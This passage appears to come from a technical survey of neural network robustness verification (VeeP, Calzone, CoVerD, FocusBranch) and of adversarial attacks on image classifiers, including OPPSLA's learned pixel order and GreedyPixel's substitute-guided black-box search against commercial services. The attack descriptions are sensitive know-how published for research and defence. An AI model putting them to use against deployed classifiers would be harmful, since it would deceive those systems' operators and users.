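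- If a shorter piece failed within the last three attempts, it replaces the prediction with the last certified length or the last failed length, whichever is smaller.
- It subtracts a small constant as a safety margin.
- It raises any length below 0.00001 to that minimum.

If a piece of the minimum length fails verification, VeeP stops and reports the part of the range it has certified. It assumes an adversarial example lies just beyond that part, but the failure doesn't prove this, since the bounds may be too loose. The certified part is safe even if the predictions were poor.

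Clipping might let VeeP keep the part of a failed piece that it has already proved. If the linear lower bound on the margin over the piece were 0.5 − 40δ, it would prove the piece up to δ = 0.0125, and VeeP could continue from there instead of starting the piece again.

### How much VeeP saves

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested VeeP on 14 combinations of network and image change, with 50 images for each. They first used a grid search to find the smallest change that caused a misclassification, which sets an upper limit on the diameter any verifier can certify. The table shows how much of that diameter each method certified and its average time. The time limit was 90 minutes on one graphics processor, or three hours on eight processors for CIFAR-10 brightness and contrast together.

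| Images and type of change | VeeP | Branch and bound | Uniform splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness (convolutional network) | 100%, 0.5 min | 100%, 1.2 min | 98%, 4.1 min |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 100%, 7.9 min | 100%, 32.1 min | 89%, 60.6 min |
| CIFAR-10, saturation | 98%, 5.6 min | 100%, 21.0 min | 96%, 68.8 min |
| CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast | 96%, 73.4 min | 49%, 144.6 min | 30%, 164.1 min |
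| ImageNet, hue | 78%, 40.6 min | 25%, 67.4 min | 37%, 68.1 min |
| ImageNet, lightness | 93%, 64.8 min | 17%, 83.4 min | 52%, 71.4 min |
| **Average of all 14** | **96%, 29 min** | **74%, 54 min** | **73%, 62 min** |

On six of the 14 combinations, branch and bound certified the whole diameter, and VeeP's advantage was mainly speed. On the harder ones, branch and bound ran out of time with much of the range unproved. The difference was even larger on two bigger networks, where VeeP certified 96% of the diameter and branch and bound certified 44%.

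In tests without a time limit on two networks and two types of change, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as uniform splitting. The number of calls alone could plausibly account for a factor of about four, since halving took nearly four times as many calls as ideal pieces in the example with 1/32 of the range. Failed calls on long pieces also tend to take more time.

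Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also compared VeeP with an ideal greedy splitter that always uses the best length for the next piece. They found each length by grid search and did not count the search time. VeeP took 1.2 times as long as the ideal splitter, so better predictions could reduce its time by at most about a sixth, unless planning several pieces ahead can beat the greedy approach.

The tests show that choosing lengths from recent results is much better than restarting from the whole range or fixing one length in advance, but they do not show that VeeP needs its two fitted curves. A simpler rule could reuse the last successful length, increase it slightly after each success and halve it after each failure. Such a rule would also take advantage of the similarity between neighbouring pieces, but the tests did not include one.

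VeeP speeds up proofs rather than the search for adversarial examples, since the experiments used a separate grid search to find those.

With two types of change, VeeP has to cover a rectangle, which it does row by row with squares whose side length it predicts in the same way. Each prediction also uses the result from the nearest square already tried, which may be in the row below. On CIFAR-10, certifying brightness and contrast together took more than nine times as long as certifying brightness alone, even with eight graphics processors instead of one. VeeP supports at most two types of change, since a third would require cubes. Predicting the size of the pieces does not remove the exponential growth that makes input splits impractical for independent pixels. When only a few pixels may change, Deng and colleagues' verifier instead uses sampling to choose how to group the pixels.

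### Reusing conflicts between pieces

VeeP uses earlier results to predict the size of the next piece. A verifier can also reuse facts it has proved about a larger piece. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that earlier queries have ruled out.

A conflict found on a region holds on every part of it, so the verifier can reuse it after cutting the region. Any counterexample in a part is also a counterexample in the whole region, where the verifier has already ruled out the conflicting combination. A conflict found on one half may not hold on the whole region or on the other half.

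In Swisa and Katz's two-neuron network, for example, the first neuron is off only if x1 is negative, and the second is on only if x1 is at least x2, which is never negative. The first neuron therefore cannot be off while the second is on, and this conflict holds on the whole region and every part of it. On the part where x1 is at least 0.5, the first neuron cannot be off at all. This second conflict holds only there, because the neuron can be off elsewhere in the region.

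Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou. The verifier first tries to verify the whole region within a short time limit. If it runs out of time, it splits the region in half along its widest side and tries both parts with a limit 1.5 times as long, and so on. Each part inherits all the conflicts found on the larger regions that contain it, so a failed attempt still contributes to the proof.

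A solver for logical formulas then compares the conflicts with each subproblem. If a subproblem fixes every state in a conflict, the verifier skips that subproblem. If it fixes all but one, the last neuron must be in the opposite of its state in the conflict. In the two-neuron network, fixing the first neuron as off also fixes the second as off, without another split.

The main test used 680 queries, each with four input dimensions, from training a neural network that certifies the safe docking of a spacecraft. Marabou solved 189 without cutting the region, so there were no conflicts to reuse. On the other 491, reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92. Marabou solved all 491 with reuse, two more than without it. Including the 189 easy queries would barely change the speedup, since each took at most five seconds.

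The inherited conflicts let the verifier skip a subproblem or fix a neuron only 1.7 times per query on average. Either each use removed a lot of work, or most of the saving came from a few queries with many uses.

The gains were smaller on two other tasks:

- **Robustness radius.** Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest radius at which a network is robust around each of 1,000 MNIST images. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35, and the number of images finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
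- **Explanations.** The verifier looked for a small set of pixels that is enough to fix the network's answer on images of traffic signs. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts to reuse. On those, the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. Recording conflicts sometimes slowed the verifier slightly during the first 20 seconds.

Inherited conflicts are always valid and involve no statistical prediction, so the verifier needs no training data and no way to recover from errors. However, conflicts generally do not carry over between neighbouring pieces, whereas VeeP's predictions do, although they can be wrong. Conflicts also do not affect where the region is cut, because Elsaleh and colleagues always halve the widest side.

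A verifier could therefore use both methods. If VeeP replaced GPUPoly with a verifier that splits neurons, it could reuse the conflicts from a failed piece on the shorter piece it tries next, because both start at the same point and the shorter one lies inside the longer. After a success, the next piece covers a new part of the input region, so VeeP could reuse only the timing and sensitivity.

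## Grouping pixels when only a few may change

VeeP can split its region with little computation because one or two numbers describe the whole change. Other attacks change only a few pixels but can set each to any value. A single box covering all such attacks would have to let every pixel take any value, so it would contain every possible image and lose the limit on how many pixels change. The verifier therefore has to consider which pixels change.

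Here, ε is the number of pixels the attacker may change, not the size of the change. A network is robust if it gives the same answer on every image that differs from the original in at most ε pixels. These images form the ℓ0 ball around the original. Checking all 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels in a 28 × 28 image would take about 77 years at one millisecond per set.

The ball is also hard to use with bound propagation, which normally works on convex regions such as boxes. A convex region contains the average of any two of its points, and the ball is not convex. When ε is 1, it contains an image that changes only pixel 1 and another that changes only pixel 2, but not their average, which changes both pixels.

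### Covering designs

If a network keeps its answer when 50 chosen pixels can all change at once, it also keeps its answer when any five of them change. One proof about 50 pixels therefore covers 2,118,760 sets of five. To certify the whole image, a verifier needs a collection of larger sets such that every set of five pixels lies inside at least one of them.

Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. It consists of blocks of k pixels, chosen so that every set of t pixels lies in at least one block. For the four pixels {1, 3, 7, 8} with k = 3 and t = 2, the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs, so three checks replace six. The pairs {1, 3}, {3, 7} and {3, 8} each appear twice, so the checks repeat some work.

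For a 784-pixel image with ε = 5, dividing the total number of sets by the number in each block gives a minimum for the number of blocks:

| Pixels per block | Sets of five in each block | Minimum number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 trillion |
| 10 | 252 | 9.7 billion |
| 20 | 15,504 | 157 million |
| 50 | 2,118,760 | 1.15 million |
| 100 | 75,287,520 | 32,400 |

Real coverings need more blocks than this because blocks overlap. Larger blocks greatly reduce the count, but they let more pixels change at once, which loosens the bounds and makes each proof more likely to fail. When a proof fails, the verifier has to cover that block with smaller ones. The best block size depends on the network and the image, so the verifier has to estimate it for each query.

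### How Calzone chooses block sizes

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, makes this estimate by sampling. According to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), Calzone draws 400 random blocks of each size k, tries to certify them, and records the share it certifies, p_k, and the average time per block, c_k. It computes bounds with GPUPoly, the incomplete verifier that VeeP also uses.

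Calzone then plans by dynamic programming, which solves the smallest cases first and builds the larger ones from them. Let N(m, k) be the number of blocks of size k in a covering of m pixels, and let T(k) be the expected time to settle one block of size k, including any smaller blocks it leads to. Then

T(k) = c_k + (1 − p_k) · min over j of [N(k, j) · T(j)],

where j runs over the sizes from ε to k − 1. A block of exactly ε pixels cannot be divided further, so if its bound fails, an exact integer-programming solver takes over. If the solver needs M seconds on average,

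T(ε) = c_ε + (1 − p_ε) · M.

For the first covering of an image with v pixels, Calzone picks the size k that minimises N(v, k) · T(k).

Here is an example for ε = 3 with three possible sizes. All the numbers are invented.

| Block size | Blocks to cover the image | Success rate | Time per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,800 | 30% | 0.2 s |
| 40 | 15,000 | 90% | 0.1 s |
| 20 | 130,000 | 100% | 0.1 s |

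Suppose that covering a failed block of 80 pixels takes either 20 blocks of 40 or 160 blocks of 20, and that covering a failed block of 40 takes 20 blocks of 20. Working upwards from the smallest size gives

- T(20) = 0.1 seconds;
- T(40) = 0.1 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.1 = 0.3 seconds;
- T(80) = 0.2 + 0.7 × 20 × 0.3 = 4.4 seconds, because 20 blocks of 40 take 6 seconds and 160 blocks of 20 take 16.

The whole image would take 7,920 seconds starting with blocks of 80 pixels, 4,500 seconds with blocks of 40, and 13,000 seconds with blocks of 20. The fastest plan starts with blocks of 40 and divides any that fail into blocks of 20. Starting with blocks of 20 would avoid all failures but take almost three times as long.

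The recurrence assumes that the parts of a failed block succeed as often as random blocks of the same size, but they probably succeed less often. Any block that contains a set of vulnerable pixels fails, and the parts of a failed block are more likely than random blocks to contain such a set.

### Choosing between coverings without building them

At each stage, Calzone uses blocks of the same size. Some efficient coverings come from finite geometry and exist only for certain numbers of points, which rarely match the number of pixels in an image. A verifier can take a covering for more points than it needs and delete the extra points, but this leaves blocks of different sizes. CoVerD, Calzone's successor, can use these uneven coverings.

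A small case shows what deletion does. Seven points can form seven blocks of three so that every pair of points lies in exactly one block. Delete any two points, and the blocks on the remaining five have sizes 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. They still contain every pair. (Four blocks of three would be enough for five points, so this is an example of uneven sizes rather than of an efficient covering.)

CoVerD has several candidate coverings to choose from, and building each of them would take too much time and memory. It predicts their block sizes instead. Suppose the original covering has v′ points in blocks of k′, with each point in equally many blocks and each pair of points in equally many blocks. If v points remain, the block sizes have

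mean = v·k′/v′,

variance = v · (k′/v′) · (1 − k′/v′) · (v′ − v)/(v′ − 1).

For the seven-point example, the mean is 5 × 3/7 = 15/7, or about 2.1, and the variance is 20/49, or about 0.4. Both match the sizes listed above and can be computed without listing the blocks.

CoVerD assumes the block sizes follow a bell curve with this mean and variance. To predict verification time, it multiplies the predicted share of blocks of each size by T(k), adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the number of blocks. The variance matters because T(k) can rise steeply with size, so a few very large blocks that fail could take more time than all the others together. CoVerD builds only the covering with the lowest predicted time, producing its blocks as it needs them. On average, this cut verification time by a factor of up to 5.1 compared with Calzone.

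### Tighter bounds for each block

Calzone and CoVerD let all the pixels in a block change at once, although the attacker can change only ε of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen removed this source of looseness in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025).

The top-t method uses the linear formula that bound propagation produces. For each pixel, the verifier computes how far that pixel alone could lower the formula's value. It then subtracts only the ε largest amounts. Suppose the formula equals 1.2 at the original image and the five pixels in a block could lower it by 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If all five can change, the bound is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, and the proof fails. If only two can change (ε = 2), the bound is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, and the proof succeeds.

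For a single linear formula, this minimum is exact even though the region is not convex. The final bound can still be loose because the formula only approximates the network.

Tighter bounds also change the best partition, because larger blocks now pass verification and the verifier needs fewer of them. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, the combined verifier, CoVerD+top-t-GP, was 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast as CoVerD, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

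### Pixel sets with a level

CoVerD+top-t-GP still requires every changed pixel to lie inside the block. FocusBranch, Deng and colleagues' verifier, relaxes this requirement. Each of its subproblems, called nodes, consists of a focus set S and a level l. At most ε − l of the changed pixels may lie outside S. If the attacker changes ε pixels, at least l of them must therefore lie inside S.

For an image with eight pixels and ε = 4, the node with focus set {1, 3, 7, 8} and level 2 allows changes to pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, since only two of them lie outside the focus set. It does not allow changes to pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because three of them lie outside.

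To bound a node, FocusBranch takes the l most damaging pixels in S, then the ε − l most damaging of all the remaining pixels. In the example, the four most damaging pixels overall might be 2, 4, 5 and 6, all outside the focus set. The node rules out that combination, so its bound is tighter than the one for the whole ball.

If the bound fails, FocusBranch splits the node in one of two ways:

- **Shrinking the focus set.** If S has more than l pixels, the verifier covers it with smaller sets that together contain every group of l pixels. The level stays the same. With focus set {1, 3, 7, 8} and level 2, the three blocks from the earlier covering example become the new focus sets.
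- **Adding a pixel.** If S has exactly l pixels, the verifier adds one more pixel in every possible way and raises the level by one. With eight pixels in the image, the focus set {1, 3} at level 2 leads to six nodes at level 3.

A node with exactly ε pixels at level ε goes to an exact solver if its bound fails. This happened in only 7.4% of the queries that FocusBranch certified.

Low levels are attractive because one proof covers many cases. A node with focus set {1, 3} and level 2 covers every set of five pixels that includes 1 and 3. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and if every pair passes, their bounds replace 2.4 trillion checks of sets of five. If some pairs fail, the verifier only has to examine the sets of three pixels whose pairs all failed. But the other three changed pixels may be anywhere in the image, which makes the bounds looser.

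### Choosing the starting level

Starting at level 0 means bounding the whole ball at once, and starting at level ε means using blocks as CoVerD+top-t-GP does. FocusBranch chooses a level for each query:

1. Sample nodes at every level and with focus sets of many sizes. Record how often the bound succeeds and how long it takes.
2. For each level, use Calzone's recurrence to find the best sequence of sizes for shrinking the focus set.
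3. Add the expected time for nodes that fail and continue to higher levels.
4. Start at the level with the lowest total.

For step 3, FocusBranch needs to predict how many nodes will remain at each higher level. If a share q of the sampled nodes with l − 1 fixed pixels fail, the estimate for level l is q² times the number of possible sets of l pixels. With 784 pixels and 1% of pairs failing, the estimate is about 8,000 of the 80 million sets of three.

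Squaring q is a rough guess. A set of three pixels contains three pairs, so if pairs failed independently, the right factor would be q³, and only about 80 sets would remain. Failures probably cluster around a few vulnerable pixels, which would make q³ too low, but that doesn't show that q² is right. Deng and colleagues call the formula inaccurate but say it works in practice.

### What FocusBranch certified

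Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch at ε = 5 on 11 networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They first ran an attack and removed images with a known adversarial example, leaving 740 queries. The time limit was 30 minutes on a machine with four graphics processors.

| Networks | Queries | CoVerD | CoVerD+top-t-GP | FocusBranch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (6) | 421 | 1 | 179 | 367 |
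| Convolutional (5) | 319 | 99 | 196 | 274 |
| **All** | **740** | **100** | **375** | **641** |

The time limit may put CoVerD at a disadvantage, since its developers allowed five hours per query. Five of the six fully connected networks were also trained to resist few-pixel changes, which generally makes a network easier to certify. On the sixth, FocusBranch certified 47 of 68 queries and CoVerD+top-t-GP certified 9.

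Across all the tests, the share of queries FocusBranch certified fell from 99.8% at ε = 3 to 98.8% at ε = 4 and 57% at ε = 6.

An exact solver given the few-pixel limit directly certified 1,245 queries on fully connected networks for ε from 3 to 6, compared with 1,235 for CoVerD+top-t-GP and 1,599 for FocusBranch. The solver certified no queries on convolutional networks.

All these results concern proofs. FocusBranch works through each level before starting the next so that it can bound many nodes together. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this can delay finding an adversarial example deep in the search, so they recommend running an attack first.

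### Separating partitioning from other improvements

Tighter bounds account for about half of FocusBranch's lead over CoVerD. CoVerD+top-t-GP keeps CoVerD's approach to coverings but uses tighter bounds, which raised the number of certified queries from 100 to 375. FocusBranch certified 266 more.

Part of that second gain comes from batching, or bounding many nodes at once on a graphics processor. CoVerD+top-t-GP can spread its work over several processors but cannot batch it. To remove this difference, Deng and colleagues ran both verifiers on one processor, bounding one node at a time. The results cover ε = 5 and 6, and also ε = 3 for two harder convolutional networks.

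| Networks | Certified by FocusBranch | Certified by CoVerD+top-t-GP | FocusBranch's speedup on queries both certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 292 | 197 | 5.5 times |
| Convolutional | 140 | 155 | 1.1 times |

On convolutional networks, FocusBranch's advantage almost disappeared. With parallel processing, it had been 11.5 times as fast as CoVerD+top-t-GP on the same networks, which Deng and colleagues attribute mainly to batching. The planner nearly always started at level ε on these networks, so both verifiers divided the problem in essentially the same way.

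Convolutional networks gain little from low levels because the formula for each early neuron depends on only a small patch of the image. A node below level ε allows at least one changed pixel to be anywhere, including in that patch, which loosens the bound considerably.

The gain on fully connected networks comes largely from partitioning. On four of these networks, FocusBranch certified 268 queries at ε = 5 and 6 without parallel processing, compared with 201 for CoVerD+top-t-GP with parallel processing. In the main test, every query that FocusBranch certified on these networks at ε = 5 started below level ε.

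An ablation on a fifth fully connected network, with parallel processing, compared the full method with versions limited to one way of splitting. At ε = 5, the full method certified 61 of 70 queries. The version that always started at level ε and only shrank focus sets certified 56, and the version that always started at level 0 and only added pixels certified 49.

CoVerD+top-t-GP certified 31 of the same 70 queries. Since it also starts at level ε and only shrinks blocks, the rise from 31 to 56 probably comes from batching and other software differences. The choice of level seems to have mattered much less on this network than on the other four.

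### What sampling errors can change

In the invented example, if the true success rate is 90%, an estimate from 400 samples would typically be within three percentage points of it. The predicted time for blocks of 40 would be 5,400 seconds if the estimate were 87% and 3,600 seconds if it were 93%. In both cases, 40 would still be the best size.

Rare failures are harder to detect. Even if all 400 sampled blocks pass, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%, or about 110 failures among 15,000 blocks. Each failure leads to more blocks, many of which may fail because of the same vulnerable pixels. Deng and colleagues found that missed failures could lead the planner to choose focus sets that were far too large, which produced a very large number of smaller ones.

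FocusBranch therefore looks for failures before it samples. Starting from level 0, it follows the nodes with the worst bounds from one level to the next. If it finds failures at a level where it can use CoVerD's coverings, it limits the average size of the focus sets in that level's first covering to 15 pixels.

A different problem arises when all the samples pass at several sizes, because the estimated success rate is then 100% for each size and tiny differences in measured time decide the plan. In the test without parallel processing, FocusBranch produced 15 certificates and CoVerD+top-t-GP produced 18 on one network at ε = 5. When Deng and colleagues repeated the run with the same settings, FocusBranch produced 18 and CoVerD+top-t-GP produced 12. Small differences between these verifiers are therefore weak evidence about which partition is better.

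Deng and colleagues later replaced the raw success rates with a smooth curve,

p_k = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b·ln k))), with b ≤ 0,

which they fit separately at each level. The curve uses samples of all sizes together and cannot rise as focus sets grow. It stays below 100% unless every sample at that level passes. They also fit a straight line to the time per node. With both changes, repeated runs chose the same plan, but the published results come from the earlier version.

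The planner fits these curves once, before the main search, whereas VeeP refits its curves before every piece. In principle, FocusBranch could also use results from the thousands of nodes it bounds later to revise the remaining plan when failures are more common than expected.

FocusBranch counts a query as timed out without trying it if the predicted time is more than twice the limit, so an overestimate can make it miss a certificate that the verifier would have found. A bad plan cannot produce a false certificate, because the samples affect only the starting level and the sizes of the focus sets, not the coverage or the validity of the bounds.

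An error in the bounds is far more dangerous. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for bound propagation, reported some images as certified even though they had known adversarial examples. Its code for few-pixel changes assumed every input value lay between 0 and 1, but some of the networks used inputs on a different scale. The underlying method was sound and used no sampling.

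## Learned search order in adversarial attacks

An attack that changes only a few pixels can stop at the first set of pixels that works, while a verifier must cover every possible set to certify the network. The attack's running time therefore depends heavily on which pixels it tries first. Some attacks use another network's gradients to choose the order, and a few learn it from earlier attacks.

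### Searching with outputs only

Most of the attacks in AutoAttack use the network's gradients. One backward pass gives the effect of a small change in each pixel, so the main remaining choice is which class to target. Rankings such as MALT's guide that choice.

A black-box attack has to work without gradients. In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) define the black-box setting as one where the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, such as class scores. They consider this setting more realistic, particularly for models that companies offer as an online service. Such an attack would have to change the input values one at a time to measure how each affects the margin. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph has 150,528.

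Researchers measure the efficiency of a black-box attack by the number of network queries it makes. A network query is one run of the network on one input, a far smaller unit of work than a query to a verifier. These queries are the attack's only source of new information about the target, and an online service may block a user who makes too many. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) attacked two commercial image-recognition services and stopped after 400 network queries per image.

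Query count is a poor guide to running time. On CIFAR-10, GreedyPixel needed 1,997 network queries per image, while a rival called MCG needed 745. GreedyPixel still took 1.8 seconds, compared with 3.7 for MCG, because it runs eight queries in parallel.

As with target classes, a better search order saves network queries only on images that have an adversarial example. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that early one-pixel attacks succeeded on up to 68% of CIFAR-10 images but about 16% of ImageNet images. A better order would therefore probably help one-pixel attacks on only a minority of ImageNet images.

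### OPPSLA's queue of pixels

A one-pixel attack may change a single pixel to any colour. Even if it tries only eight colours per pixel, with red, green and blue each at its minimum or maximum, a CIFAR-10 image has 8,192 candidates and an ImageNet photograph has 401,408. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, point out that many attackers can make only a few thousand network queries. Their system, OPPSLA, learns from training images which pixels to try first.

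OPPSLA produces a short attack program by filling the gaps in a fixed, handwritten sketch. The program keeps the pixel locations in a queue. It takes the next location, changes that pixel and runs the network. If the attempt fails, a set of conditions determines whether other locations move forward or back in the queue. These conditions are the gaps that OPPSLA learns to fill, and they can depend on the image's pixels and the classifier's output.

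Here is an invented example with eight pixels in a row. The queue starts near the middle, in the order 4, 5, 3, 6, 2, 7, 1, 8, and only a change to pixel 7 fools the network. The program has learned two conditions:

- If a change lowers the correct class's score by less than 0.02, move the neighbouring pixels to the back.
- If it lowers the score by more than 0.1, move the neighbouring pixels to the front.

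Changing pixel 4 lowers the score by 0.01, so pixels 5 and 3 move to the back of the queue and pixel 6 is next. Changing pixel 6 lowers the score by 0.2, so pixel 7 moves to the front, and changing it succeeds on the third attempt. The original order would have taken six attempts. Poor reordering conditions could delay pixel 7 but not remove it from the queue.

To find good conditions, OPPSLA uses a random search inspired by the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Such a search repeatedly makes a random change to the current program and measures how many network queries the new version needs on the training images. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse program, which helps it escape local optima. In a common version, the search accepts a program that needs d more queries per image with probability exp(−βd). With β = 0.02, it would accept a program that needs 20 more queries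 per image 67% of the time and one that needs 100 more 14% of the time.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested OPPSLA on several deep networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report a state-of-the-art success rate, often with about a tenth as many network queries as existing attacks. Morshed and colleagues report a smaller reduction, by a factor of three, relative to differential evolution, the evolutionary search used in early one-pixel attacks. Both comparisons are with attacks that search differently, so they don't separate the effect of the skeleton from that of the learned conditions.

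Training also needs many network queries. With eight colours per pixel, 100 CIFAR-10 training images have 819,200 candidates. A training program could run the network once on each candidate, store the results and use them to test any number of attack programs. If the learned order then saved 1,000 queries per image, the savings would exceed the queries used in training after about 820 images.

An attacker with only a few thousand network queries could not train on the target, so they would have to train on their own network and hope that the program would transfer. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen found that OPPSLA's programs do transfer to other classifiers, while earlier one-pixel attacks start from scratch on every classifier and image. Morshed and colleagues mention transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet18, both convolutional networks, and warn that the conditions may overfit. They also found almost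 no tests of one-pixel attacks on vision transformers, so it is unclear how well the programs would transfer to those.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also extended OPPSLA to attacks on several pixels, in which it tries to change as few as possible.

### GreedyPixel's order from a substitute

GreedyPixel needs no training on earlier attacks. It takes its order from a substitute model, a network for the same task whose gradients the attacker can compute. In the main tests, the attack may change every pixel, but each colour value by at most ε = 4/255. It has five steps:

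1. Compute the gradient of the substitute's margin at the original image. For each pixel, add up the absolute values for red, green and blue.
2. Sort the pixels from the highest total to the lowest.
3. Take the next pixel and run the target network on eight versions of the image, with each of the pixel's three colour values either raised or lowered by ε.
4. Keep the version with the lowest margin if that margin is lower than before. Otherwise leave the pixel as it was.
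5. Stop when the margin is negative or the budget runs out.

Wang and colleagues try only the largest permitted changes because attacks tend to use them. In 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, about 70% of the changes were at the limit. With only these changes, one pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 network queries, while trying every combination of them would take 2^3,072.

### Visiting each pixel once

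One of Wang and colleagues' arguments for a fixed order is that it avoids repetition. An image with M pixels takes M steps if the attack visits each pixel once. Suppose the attack instead picks a pixel at random each time and may pick the same one again. After it has visited k pixels, the chance that the next pick is new is (M − k)/M, so finding a new pixel takes M/(M − k) picks on average. Adding this up for every k from 0 to M − 1 gives

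M · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) ≈ M ln M.

For the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, the exact sum is about 7,700 picks, or 7.5 times as many as with a fixed order.

As Wang and colleagues note, any fixed order has this advantage, even a random one. It justifies avoiding repeated pixels, but not using a substitute's gradients. It also matters less for an attack that stops early. GreedyPixel's 1,997 network queries per CIFAR-10 image are enough for about 250 pixels. Picking a pixel at random 250 times would reach about 222 different pixels, so only 11% of the picks would be repeats.

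A single pass may also miss improvements, because a later change can alter the best choice for an earlier pixel. Wang and colleagues' statement that no change to a single pixel can lower the margin further after one pass is therefore not true in general. Suppose two values x and y start at 0, the attack can set each to −1 or 1, and together they change the margin by x + 3y + 2xy. The attack first sets x to −1 and then y to −1, for a total change of −2. Switching x to 1 would now give −4, but the attack would find this only on a second pass.

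### When the substitute is inaccurate

The substitute's pixel order helps GreedyPixel only if pixels with large gradients in the substitute also have large gradients in the target. Wang and colleagues argue instead that the order beats a random one as long as the two networks' gradients at each pixel point in broadly the same direction. But direction matters little, because GreedyPixel tries all eight combinations of raised and lowered values at each pixel and so finds the right change even if the substitute's gradient points exactly the wrong way. Suppose pixel A's gradient total is 10 in the substitute and 1 in the target, while pixel B's is 2 in the substitute and 5 in the target. The attack starts with A, although B is more useful, even if the gradient directions agree perfectly at both pixels.

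GreedyPixel keeps a change only if it lowers the target's margin, so a wrong order wastes queries but does no other harm. An attack that relies entirely on the substitute has no such check. DeCoWA, which builds its adversarial examples without querying the target, succeeded on 8.7% of CIFAR-10 images when the substitute and target were different networks, and on 70.5% when they were the same.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the order by running GreedyPixel with different substitutes and with a random order, on 1,000 images per data set. They allowed up to 20,000 network queries per image, and the averages appear to count a failed attack as 20,000. Every version succeeded on all the CIFAR-10 images.

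| Source of the order | CIFAR-10, average network queries | ImageNet, average network queries | ImageNet, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own gradients | 1,510 | 7,826 | 86.1% |
| Best of three substitutes | 1,997 | 13,152 | 60.0% |
| Worst of three substitutes | 2,052 | 13,563 | 57.6% |
| Random order | 2,220 | 14,149 | 54.9% |

The best substitute saved 10% of the network queries on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet, whereas using the target's own gradients saved 32% and 45%. Order can thus greatly reduce queries on ImageNet, but these substitutes achieved only a small part of that reduction. The three substitutes gave similar results, so which one was used mattered less than whether one was used.

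### GreedyPixel compared with other attacks

The table compares GreedyPixel with the most successful competing attack on each network, again with a limit of 20,000 network queries and ε = 4/255. MCG uses a model trained in advance to generate changes, and GFCS combines gradients from a substitute network with feedback from the target network.

| Target network | GreedyPixel, success rate | GreedyPixel, network queries | Best rival, success rate | Best rival, network queries |
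|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | 100% | 1,997 | MCG, 99.5% | 745 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 60.0% | 13,152 | GFCS, 42.2% | 12,217 |
| Vision transformer (ImageNet) | 37.8% | 16,096 | GFCS, 24.0% | 15,769 |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 84.7% | 6,662 | GFCS, 71.5% | 6,198 |

On ResNet-50, GreedyPixel led GFCS by 17.8 percentage points. With a random order it would still have led by 12.7 points, so the order contributed about five points and most of the advantage comes from testing each pixel exhaustively.

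On CIFAR-10, MCG, which is trained in advance, needed far fewer network queries than GreedyPixel and succeeded almost as often. This is some evidence for learning from past data, although the query count excludes MCG's training. Wang and colleagues had no MCG code for ImageNet and did not include Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, as a separate black-box baseline.

GreedyPixel's best results are on networks trained to resist adversarial examples. On three such CIFAR-10 networks, it succeeded on 16.4%, 14.0% and 21.3% of images using only the networks' outputs. AutoAttack, with full access to the gradients, did better by at most half a percentage point.

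In another test, the attacks could change a pixel by any amount. GreedyPixel succeeded on all the CIFAR-10 images with an average of 318 network queries, while BruSLe, an attack designed to change few pixels, succeeded on 98.7% with 367. But BruSLe could change only ten pixels per image, while GreedyPixel had no such limit, and 318 queries are enough to test about 40 pixels.

### Active learning for substitute models

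GreedyPixel uses substitute models that other researchers have already trained. In a popular approach from the 2010s, the attacker trained a substitute on the target's outputs, used the substitute's gradients to create adversarial examples, and hoped that they would also fool the target.

The attacker started with a few images and had the target classify them. After training the substitute on the answers, the attacker used its gradients to create a new image from each existing one, had the target classify the new images, and repeated the process. The number of images doubled each round, so 100 images would become 6,400 after six rounds.

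Li, Yi and Zhang (2018), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning*, reduced this number by sending the target only the k most informative images per round. They tried two measures of how informative an image is, both based on the substitute's class probabilities:

- **Entropy**, −Σ p log p, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes.
- **The gap between the two highest probabilities**, which is small when the image lies close to a boundary between two classes.

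Gap and entropy can rank images differently. With three classes, an image with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a gap of 0 and an entropy of 0.69, while an image with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a gap of 0.1 and an entropy of 1.09. Choosing the smallest gap selects the first image, while choosing the highest entropy selects the second.

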